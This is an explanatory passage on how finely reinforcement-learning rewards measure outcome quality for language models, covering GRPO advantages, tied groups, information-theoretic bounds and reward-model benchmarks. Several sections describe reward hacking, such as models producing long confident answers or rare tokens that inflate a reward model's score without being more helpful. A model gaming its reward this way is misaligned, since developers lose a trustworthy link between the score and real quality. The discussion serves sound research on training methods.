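# How finely a reward measures outcome quality, and what that does to reinforcement learning

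## What does it mean for a reward to be sensitive to outcome quality?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring function gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about quality, so if two attempts differ in quality but get the same reward, nothing in the training favours the better one. A reward is sensitive to outcome quality to the extent that it gives better outcomes higher scores and equally good outcomes equal scores.

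The *policy* is the model being trained. Formally, it is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible *outcome* *y*, given a task or prompt *x*. An outcome is whatever the model produces in one attempt, such as an answer, a program or a played game. Training assigns each outcome a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the policy to raise it. Lambert (2026) illustrates these terms with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The policy switches a heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A room at 67 degrees gets the same reward as a room at 40. Rooms at 70 and 71.5 degrees also get the same reward, so a thermostat trained this way might settle anywhere inside the band.

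*True quality* is how good an outcome is by the standard its designers care about. They can rarely compute it, so the reward is a proxy. For open-ended tasks, such as explaining an economic concept, the usual proxy is the output of a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. It is typically trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, and it outputs a number with many decimal places. For tasks with checkable answers, a short program can compute the reward, which is then called a *verifiable reward*. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are small checks with known correct results. Lambert notes that some set-ups give 1 only when every test passes, while others give partial credit in proportion to the number passed.

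*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses *base objective* for the criterion by which the training process selects among possible models. In reinforcement learning, that is generally the expected reward. A trained model may come to pursue an objective of its own, which can differ from the base objective. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may learn to head for red things, and the difference appears only when the doors are blue. How finely a reward measures outcome quality is a property of the base objective. Making the reward finer changes what training selects for, but it doesn't settle what the resulting model pursues in new surroundings.

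### From a score to an update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a *policy gradient*. The policy produces some outcomes, the reward scores them, and the algorithm nudges the model's parameters to make the better-scoring outcomes more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable, in proportion to how much better or worse they are. In symbols:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

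Here J is the expected reward, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives outcome y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. E is the average over outcomes the policy produces. The multiplier A is the *advantage*, an outcome's reward relative to the average for the same prompt. A positive advantage pushes the outcome's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

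The simplest version of the formula uses the raw reward in place of A. Subtracting an average reward, or any other amount that is the same for all outcomes of a prompt, can make the updates less noisy. It leaves the expected update unchanged because the outcomes' probabilities always sum to one, so the effect of a constant cancels out. The expected update therefore depends only on differences in reward between outcomes of the same prompt. If a coarse reward gives the same value, whether 0, 1 or 17, to every outcome the policy can produce for a prompt, the expected update from that prompt is zero.

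Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i in a group of G is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

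that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version every token (word or word fragment) of the answer gets the same advantage. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 answers per question; many later ones use far fewer.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Two answers with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as two answers with scores of 0 and 1 would. Lambert points out that questions on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, have a small standard deviation, so the few exceptions get large advantages. Some variants leave out the division for this reason, but this gives less weight to hard questions that only one or two attempts solved.

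### The KL penalty and reward hacking

A language model enters reinforcement learning with a great deal of ability from earlier training, and an update that chases the reward too far can destroy it. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge on the policy for moving away from the policy it started from. Training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is the starting policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. It is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

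Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises this quantity. It multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The odds between any two outcomes therefore change by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. If two outcomes receive the same reward, the odds between them stay as they were in the starting policy, even with unlimited training. The penalty is less common than it used to be, and Lambert reports that many recipes for training models to reason switch it off entirely.

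*Reward hacking* is raising the reward without raising true quality. Lambert's examples for language models include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise a reward model's score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which true quality must end up below that of the starting policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward "hackable", meaning that it could mislead, if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from true quality.

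Their example of a cleaning robot shows that leaving detail out of a reward is sometimes harmless and sometimes not. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the robot earns 1 for each room cleaned. This reward ignores real differences between rooms, but it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (reward 2, worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (reward 1, worth 3). So besides slowing training down, a coarse reward can steer it toward worse outcomes when the differences it omits outweigh the ones it captures.

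### Eight programs

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem, and a checker runs each on the same tests. Two programs pass none of the tests, two pass a quarter, two pass half and two pass three quarters. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to score such a group. The coarser pass/fail reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The finer pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed.

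| Tests passed | Number of programs | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |

Under pass/fail, all eight rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The formula itself gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Under the pass rate, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the advantages take four values evenly spaced around zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures in GRPO depend on a convention. The standard deviation here divides the summed squares by eight, and software that divides by seven gives advantages of about ±1.25 and ±0.42.

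Now suppose that one of the two best programs had passed every test. The pass/fail reward now distinguishes between the programs, giving the correct one an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Under the pass rate, the correct program gets +1.80, but the remaining program at 75 per cent also gets +1.04, and the two at 50 per cent get +0.28 each. The finer reward therefore changes the direction of the update as well as its size, because it makes three failing programs more likely. Whether this helps depends on whether those programs are steps towards a correct one.

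Groups with no successes are common on hard tasks. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored answers in groups of six against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. Under an all-or-nothing version of the score, only 21 of 6,000 answers scored above zero. Some answers that got zero had rubric scores as high as 0.92 out of 1.

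### Six properties that are easy to confuse

People call rewards like the pass rate finer, denser, richer or more informative, without distinguishing several properties that can vary separately. The eight programs illustrate only some of these properties.

*Grain* is the smallest difference in quality that a reward records. Pass/fail has the coarsest grain. A pass rate over four tests moves in steps of a quarter, and one over a hundred tests moves in steps of a hundredth. The two rewards in the example differ in grain by construction.

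Grain is how finely a score distinguishes values, not how often the score arrives. The literature uses "reward granularity" for both. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), it means the number of levels on the scale, which the experiments set at two, four, six or eight. In Lambert's textbook, it means whether the reward comes at every step or once for the whole response. All combinations of the two exist. One experiment in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studies language models that call external tools, replaces an exact-match score with one for partial word overlap but still gives it only at the end, so the reward becomes finer but no more frequent. A process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, often has just three labels (wrong, neutral, correct), so its scores are frequent but coarse. Frequent scores mainly help assign credit to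 the right parts of an attempt. They can also produce a finer total, since ten steps marked −1, 0 or 1 can add up to any of 21 sums.

*Range* is where the reward's scale stops. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes mathematics runs under pass/fail in which the easy problems come to produce groups of all-correct attempts, while the hard ones still produce all-wrong groups. The attempts in each group tie, so their advantages are zero. All-wrong groups tie because the reward has no steps between worthless and correct, and partial credit could separate the attempts. Partial credit doesn't help with all-correct groups, because those attempts are already at the top of the scale. Only a reward that extends above "correct", for instance one that also gives faster programs a higher score, could separate them. The pass rate has the same ceiling as pass/fail,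 and the eight programs are all below it, so they don't illustrate range.

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of outcomes that a reward puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that a tie in the reward counts as right only when the two outcomes are equally good. If the fraction of tests passed were the true quality of a program, the pass rate would get all 28 pairs in the example right. A pass/fail reward would get only the 4 pairs of equally good programs right, an accuracy of 14 per cent.

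The example assumes, but cannot show, that the pass rate ranks programs by how close they are to being correct. Li and colleagues found that it is an unreliable guide to this. A brute-force program may pass most of the tests even though it can't be refined into a correct solution, and a sound program with one small mistake may fail nearly all of them. If the programs at 75 per cent are of the first kind and those at 25 per cent are of the second, the advantages in the table push the model away from the solution.

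*Reward variance* measures how widely rewards vary across the outcomes that the current policy is likely to produce. (It is distinct from the noise in the gradient estimate, which researchers also call variance.) Razin and colleagues give an equivalent form, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outcomes drawn at random from the policy. In the example, reward variance is zero under pass/fail and about 0.08 under the pass rate.

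Ranking accuracy depends on the order of the scores, and reward variance depends on the gaps between them, so either can be high while the other is low. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 for the four levels of program would rank them as well as the pass rate does, but with 1/625 of the variance. Some of that difference comes only from the scale of the scores, and Razin and colleagues rescale reward models before comparing them so that the variance reflects real separation. The variance also depends on the policy. If a stronger model's programs all pass the same tests, the variance falls to zero even though the reward hasn't changed.

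A finer-grained reward does not guarantee more variance, because different outcomes can still receive the same reward. *OceanCoder* (2026), a language model that writes ocean-engineering simulations, was trained on groups of four candidates using a reward with four levels. Rewards differed within 142 of 438 groups, compared with 118 under a pass/fail reward, so about two thirds of the groups were still tied.

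*Specificity* is how often a reward treats equally good outcomes as equal. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lack of specificity with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. One widely used reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. If gaps of up to 3 points count as ties, this reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one 83 per cent of the time, but treated two right answers as equal only 25 per cent of the time.

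The same paper shows that ranking accuracy, as Razin and colleagues define it, is a weighted sum of the ability to separate unequal outcomes and the ability to equate equal ones, with weights given by how often each kind of pair occurs. Benchmarks for reward models mostly contain pairs in which one answer is better, so a high benchmark score is evidence of the first ability but provides little information about the second, specificity. The eight programs do not test specificity either if we know only their pass rates. Two equally good programs might well fail different numbers of tests, because one program's mistake happens to affect more tests.

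*Random error* is the part of a score that would change if the same outcome were scored again. A language model acting as judge may give an essay 7 out of 10 on one reading and 8 on the next. Ordinary unit tests have almost no random error, and the example has none.

Random error and poor specificity look alike within a single group, because in both cases equally good answers get different scores. GRPO makes them look even more alike by dividing by the standard deviation, so eight equally good answers with scores scattered between 0.49 and 0.51 get advantages of ordinary size. Over many groups, a judge's random errors favour different answers and their effects on the policy tend to cancel, whereas a preference for famous singles champions over doubles players pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that a policy can learn such a preference, and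 in their analysis this is how low specificity leads to reward hacking.

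## Why does learning slow when different outcomes get the same score?

A group of attempts that all earn the same reward teaches the policy nothing, yet costs as much computation as any other group. Under a pass/fail reward, the frequency of such ties depends on the *pass rate* p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A group of G attempts ties if all of them succeed or all of them fail, so the probability of a tie is

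p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Tie among 8 attempts | Tie among 16 | Tie among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so groups tie as often on a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts as on one that it fails once in a hundred. Ties can therefore be common even when the average pass rate is moderate. If a policy solves half of its training problems 99 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time, it averages 50 per cent, yet 92 per cent of its groups of eight tie. Larger groups tie less often, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much computation to generate as a group of eight.

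### Why ties become more common during training

As training raises pass rates, problems move down the table. In *DAPO*, an openly published recipe for training reasoning models, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of problems the policy got right on every attempt kept rising. They also found that answers became less varied early in training, with those in some groups becoming nearly identical. A policy that gives the same answer every time has a pass rate of 0 or 1 on each problem, so lost variety produces ties even if average accuracy hasn't improved.

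Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using groups of eight attempts. The share of attempts in groups where every attempt got the same score rose from about 60 per cent to over 80 per cent, so by the end fewer than one attempt in five had any effect on learning.

Tied groups also weaken the updates from the other groups in a batch. They add nothing to the gradient but still count in the average, which makes the update smaller. The update is also noisier because it is based on fewer problems. Xu and Ding estimate that ties multiply the variance of the gradient by 1/(1 − probability of a tie), which is about 1.8 for groups of eight at a pass rate of 0.9. With a KL penalty, a tied group still produces an update, but as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out, the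 penalty then dominates and only pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

### Replacing tied groups

*DAPO* handles ties with *dynamic sampling*. It generates 16 answers to each problem, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest gain from any single change in the recipe, but Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another, so the figure measures only the gain from adding dynamic sampling to the other four.

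The cost is the computation spent on discarded answers. Xu and Ding work it out for a simple scheme that keeps sampling one problem until it has at least one success and one failure. If the first attempt succeeds, the expected wait for a failure is 1/(1 − p) further attempts, and if it fails, the expected wait for a success is 1/p. The expected total is

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

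which is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99. Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* moves on to other problems instead, so its cost depends on the whole training set. If 80 per cent of groups tie, it has to generate five groups for each one it keeps.

Yu and colleagues report that this hardly affects total training time, because generation has to wait for the longest answers anyway and the policy needs fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. But in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps took 905 GPU hours with the *DAPO* recipe and 528 with ordinary GRPO, because generating answers took nearly twice as long per step. The two findings are compatible, since Yu and colleagues measured the time to reach a given accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues measured the time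 for a given number of steps. The *DAPO* runs did end with higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 39.8 per cent against 37.9, though some of that gain comes from other parts of the recipe.

### Predicting which problems will tie

Zhao and colleagues filter problems before the policy attempts them, so that it doesn't generate answers that would be discarded. A small language model, BERT, predicts the policy's current pass rate on each problem from its text, and training uses only problems with a predicted rate between 0.2 and 0.8. BERT learns from the rewards that training already produces, so its predictions adjust as the policy improves. Filtering starts after the first 100 steps because BERT's early predictions are poor and would remove useful problems.

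This took 530 GPU hours, almost the same as ordinary GRPO, and reached an average accuracy of 39.4 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues replaced dynamic sampling in the *DAPO* recipe with the predictor, accuracy rose to 40.3 per cent with the same compute. The benefit depends on the training set. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 0.3 points on a set of mostly moderate problems, and 1.5 points on a harder set. The cut-offs also discard problems that would have been useful, because nearly three quarters of groups of eight are still mixed at a pass rate of 0.85.

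Xu and Ding remove the groups. They keep a running estimate of each problem's pass rate and subtract it from the reward of a single attempt, so they don't have to compare attempts with each other. They also choose problems more often when the estimate is near one half. Their method raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 answers from 60.4 per cent with GRPO to 63.8, but the accuracy of individual answers only from 55.7 to 56.0. A running estimate can't make an easy problem informative. If the expected pass rate is 0.99, a correct answer has an advantage of only 0.01 before rescaling, and the rare failure still provides most of the signal.

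### Steering groups towards an even split

A group that contains both successes and failures can still provide little to learn from if one outcome is rare. With k successes among eight attempts, there are k(8 − k) ways to pair a success with a failure, which gives 16 pairs for an even split, 15 for three or five successes, and 7 for one or seven. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore change where attempts start so that more groups have close to four successes.

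If only one or two attempts succeed, the method saves the opening of a successful attempt and has the policy continue from there, which makes the problem easier. If six or seven succeed, it saves the opening of a failed attempt, so the policy has to recover from a bad start. Training rewards or penalizes only the part the policy newly writes. A controller lengthens or shortens the saved openings to keep the pass rate of the new attempts near one half.

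On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this halved the time a 14-billion-parameter model needed to match the best score of ordinary training, from 133 hours to 66. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 268 hours to 173. Most of the benefit was in speed. The 14-billion model also peaked higher, at 29.5 per cent against 27.4, but the 32-billion model and two smaller models trained on mathematics peaked at about the same scores as with ordinary training.

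One comparison separates the effect of balance from the effect of avoiding ties. Ordinary training on mathematics had 66 mixed groups per step and converged in 211 steps. Training with saved openings of a fixed length had 85 mixed groups per step and converged in 131 steps. Training with the controller had slightly fewer mixed groups, 80, but they were closer to an even split, and it converged in 110 steps. The method cannot help with problems on which all eight attempts fail, because there is no successful opening to save.

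The count of pairs also assumes that each success is a good example to learn from, which is least likely to hold on the hardest problems. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, models trained on easy and medium problems did better than models trained on the full set, which also included problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Training on one hard problem at a time sometimes improved accuracy on other problems, but often reduced it sharply, in some cases below that of the starting model. In one example, the policy answered a geometry problem with no reasoning, just the number 40, which was correct and so earned full reward. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, so it strongly reinforces a lucky guess when that guess is the only success.

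### Breaking ties with random noise

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties by adding a small random number to each reward before computing the advantages, rather than by selecting problems. In most experiments, the number lies between −0.05 and 0.05 or comes from a bell curve of similar width. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 89.1 to 90.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Runs with the added noise took about 1,000 steps to pass the accuracy that ordinary GRPO reached after 9,000. Llama and Mistral models also improved.

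This is puzzling, because the noise is unrelated to which answer is better. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but their proof omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns even slight noise among tied rewards into advantages of ordinary size. Tied groups, which previously produced no update, therefore get full-sized updates in random directions. The updates from mixed groups change little, because their rewards already have a standard deviation of at least 0.33.

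Random updates could help by keeping the policy varied, which is the explanation Wei and colleagues favour. The training algorithm could also bias these updates. PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can raise a token's probability. Yu and colleagues show that the usual limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, but hardly restricts one with probability 0.9. Updates that average to zero before this limit may not do so after it, and may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which entirely random rewards improved Qwen models, so higher accuracy under noise isn't in itself evidence that the policy has learned more about quality.

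Their own experiments only partly support an explanation based on ties. As that explanation would predict, adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores, which rarely tie, made no discernible difference. But ties don't fully explain why the amount of noise mattered. Noise of 0.05 worked best, 0.01 helped only a little, and 0.5 could do harm, which makes sense because that much noise can blur the gap between right and wrong. In a fully tied group, however, the division cancels the size of the noise, so 0.01 should work about as well as 0.05. Either much of the benefit comes from somewhere other than tied groups, or ordinary variation between runs accounts for part of the pattern.

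Wei and colleagues also cite a theorem by Razin and colleagues that low reward variance makes training slow, and argue that noise raises the variance. But the theorem only sets a minimum training time, and lowering that minimum doesn't make training faster. The theorem also concerns differences in reward between outcomes, and noise drawn separately for each attempt doesn't change those differences on average.

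### How much information a score carries

Information theory puts a number on what a score can teach. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-hundred event carries 6.6 bits. A pass/fail reward is a success with probability p and a failure with probability 1 − p, so the average information in it, its *entropy*, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

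The entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, the only point where its slope, log₂((1 − p)/p), is zero. It falls to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 0.75, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. Zhu and colleagues give this peak as one of their reasons for steering groups towards a pass rate of one half. They add that it describes the signal available to an update but doesn't prove that every training set should consist of problems with a 50 per cent pass rate.

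A reward with k levels carries at most log₂ k bits, and it carries that much only if all levels are equally likely. Four levels allow 2 bits, and a pass rate over 100 tests, which has 101 levels, allows 6.7. Doubling the number of levels raises the maximum by just one bit, and the reward may carry far less than the maximum. If 90 per cent of a policy's programs pass no tests and the rest are spread evenly over the other 100 levels, the reward carries about 1.1 bits. A reward that recorded only whether a program passed any test would carry less than half as much.

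Entropy counts every difference in the score, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. The information that a score carries *about* quality is

I(score; quality) = H(score) − H(score | quality)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains about the score once the true quality is known. For a score without errors, that term is zero. Suppose instead that half of all attempts are correct and a checker gives the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time. The verdict still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that is error, which leaves 0.53. On harder problems the same checker loses a larger share. If 10 per cent of attempts are correct, an error-free verdict would carry 0.47 bits, and this one carries 0.21.

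The same calculation shows how scoring errors limit what a finer scale can add. A judge that scores essays from 1 to 10 could convey up to 3.3 bits per score. If each score is equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, error accounts for about 1.6 of those bits, and the score conveys no more than three or four error-free levels would. Noise of the kind that *ReDit* adds is an extreme case, because it gives the reward many more distinct values, and so a much higher entropy, but adds no information about quality.

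### Bits per episode

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues use this reasoning to bound how much a policy gradient can learn from one *episode*, an attempt with a single reward at the end. The update from an episode is S · A, where S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely and A is the advantage. The policy and the attempt determine S before anyone scores the attempt, so S reveals nothing about what the reward favours. Only A does. Writing U for the update and R for the unknown reward function, and taking the training history as given,

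I(U; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

where B is the number of values that the advantage can take. The bound does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the attempt. Under pass/fail it is about one bit, whether the attempt runs to a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. In supervised training, where the model learns to predict each token of a given text, the information grows with the number of tokens. For attempts of a few thousand tokens, Schulman and colleagues put the difference at roughly a thousandfold per token.

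If reinforcement learning takes in so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. *LoRA Without Regret* tested this using *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices, adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin matrices. The smallest version, rank 1, gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 3 million adjustable parameters. A run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters, within the noise in the results. In supervised training, low-rank versions fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store.

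The result fits the argument, but the test was lenient. Thinking Machines Lab cites an earlier finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-1 version had room for some 6 million bits. It would probably have passed even if each attempt had taught the model ten bits. The experiments also scored answers only as correct or incorrect, so they don't show whether a finer reward would need more parameters. A stricter test would use far fewer parameters. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, describes a method in which the final change to the model must fit into a few kilobytes, or some tens of thousands of bits. It reports that reinforcement learning with so few parameters often gives sub-optimal results, which it attributes to the sparse reward. Its method therefore first trains a model with no limit on parameters, then teaches a small version to imitate it token by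 token. So a small set of parameters may be able to hold what a larger set learned through reinforcement learning, even if applying reinforcement learning directly to the small set works poorly.

Schulman and colleagues note that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also learned to predict what happens during an attempt, such as the output of a tool, could extract much more information. Policy gradients can also learn less than one bit per episode. If the starting policy never earns any reward, it learns nothing, however many episodes it runs.

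*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information pretraining and RL offer per token. Ord estimates that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict internet text, offers about 16 bits per token at the start and perhaps 3 for most of its course. In RL, a reasoning problem that takes over 10,000 tokens to answer offers less than one bit in total. For a software task that takes a million tokens, the information per token is about a millionth of that in pretraining.

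Finer rewards would do little to close a gap of that size. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits of information, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also cautions that the whole comparison is between upper limits, which training may not reach, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely does.

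### Why training on so few bits works

Reinforcement learning nevertheless improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that describes itself as speculative, notes that strong gains can appear within as few as ten updates, which would be close to impossible in pretraining. The essay accepts that the reward supplies fewer bits than pretraining does, but argues that their relevance matters more than their number. The reward concerns the task itself, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text has little bearing on whether it will solve a given problem. For that task, the extra bits are noise that can drown out the few relevant ones.

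The essay cites as evidence that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than a policy gradient, even though imitation gives a signal on every token and so would be favoured by a count of bits. But for fresh attempts under a reward of 1 or 0, imitating the successes is the same as a policy gradient that uses the raw reward, because the failures are multiplied by zero. Subtracting the average reward only reduces the noise. Imitation also tends to reuse the same attempts after the policy has changed. Its poorer results could therefore come from noisier or out-of-date updates, even with the same objective. That fits the essay's emphasis on signal and noise, but not its claim that the objective is the only remaining difference.

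The essay also assumes that the reward is perfectly specified. If a checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a good part of each bit is noise too. Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects models that rely on it more heavily to improve less in areas they were not trained on, and the essay also describes the gains as narrow.

Both accounts fit the fact that reinforcement learning works best on models that are already capable. According to the essay, which credits the point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, pretraining must first bring the pass rate to a reasonable level. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the correct one-token answer, being shown that answer provides 16.6 bits of information, while a pass/fail verdict on its own guess provides 0.0002 bits on average. At a pass rate of one half, each provides 1 bit. This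 is also the essay's explanation for why developers now put so much work into *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict examples of the behaviour they want. Mid-training provides many bits per token while the pass rate is still too low for a reward to provide much information, and it reduces how much reinforcement learning then has to change the model.

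## Does a reward model that ranks better train a better policy?

Most researchers compare reward models by ranking accuracy, largely because reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has labelled the better one. The standard method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, turns the rewards of two answers into a predicted probability that people prefer the first:

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

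Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the labels. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change the predictions. A score of 4.2 therefore means little on its own, and nobody has a true value to compare it with. But anyone with labelled pairs can check whether the better answer got the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason why ranking accuracy became the usual test.

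*RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model rates the chosen answer to a prompt above the rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, on which reward models score about 20 points lower. Most of its prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time instead of 50.

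The new benchmark averages scores from six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and *ties*. The ties domain tests specificity, using prompts with several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

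The best reward model in the original results was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 84.1. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 on precise instructions. It was still the strongest conventional reward model in the June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). Newer systems that score answers against written criteria have overtaken it on some scores. The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reached 81.9 on precise instructions, against 64.1 for Skywork in the same comparison, but was far behind on safety, at 72.4. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines written criteria with an overall score and small programs that check explicit constraints. This combination had the best overall result of the systems compared, including Skywork.

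### Choosing answers and training on them

Reward models with higher benchmark scores tend to do better when they are used to choose between finished answers. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills had a correlation of 0.87 with their *RewardBench 2* scores.

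Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks all answers correctly, is always optimal for best-of-N. The answer with the highest reward is then the best of the N, so no other reward model can lead to a better choice. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1.

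| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on preference data from other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

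(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are comparable down the table but not across it.)

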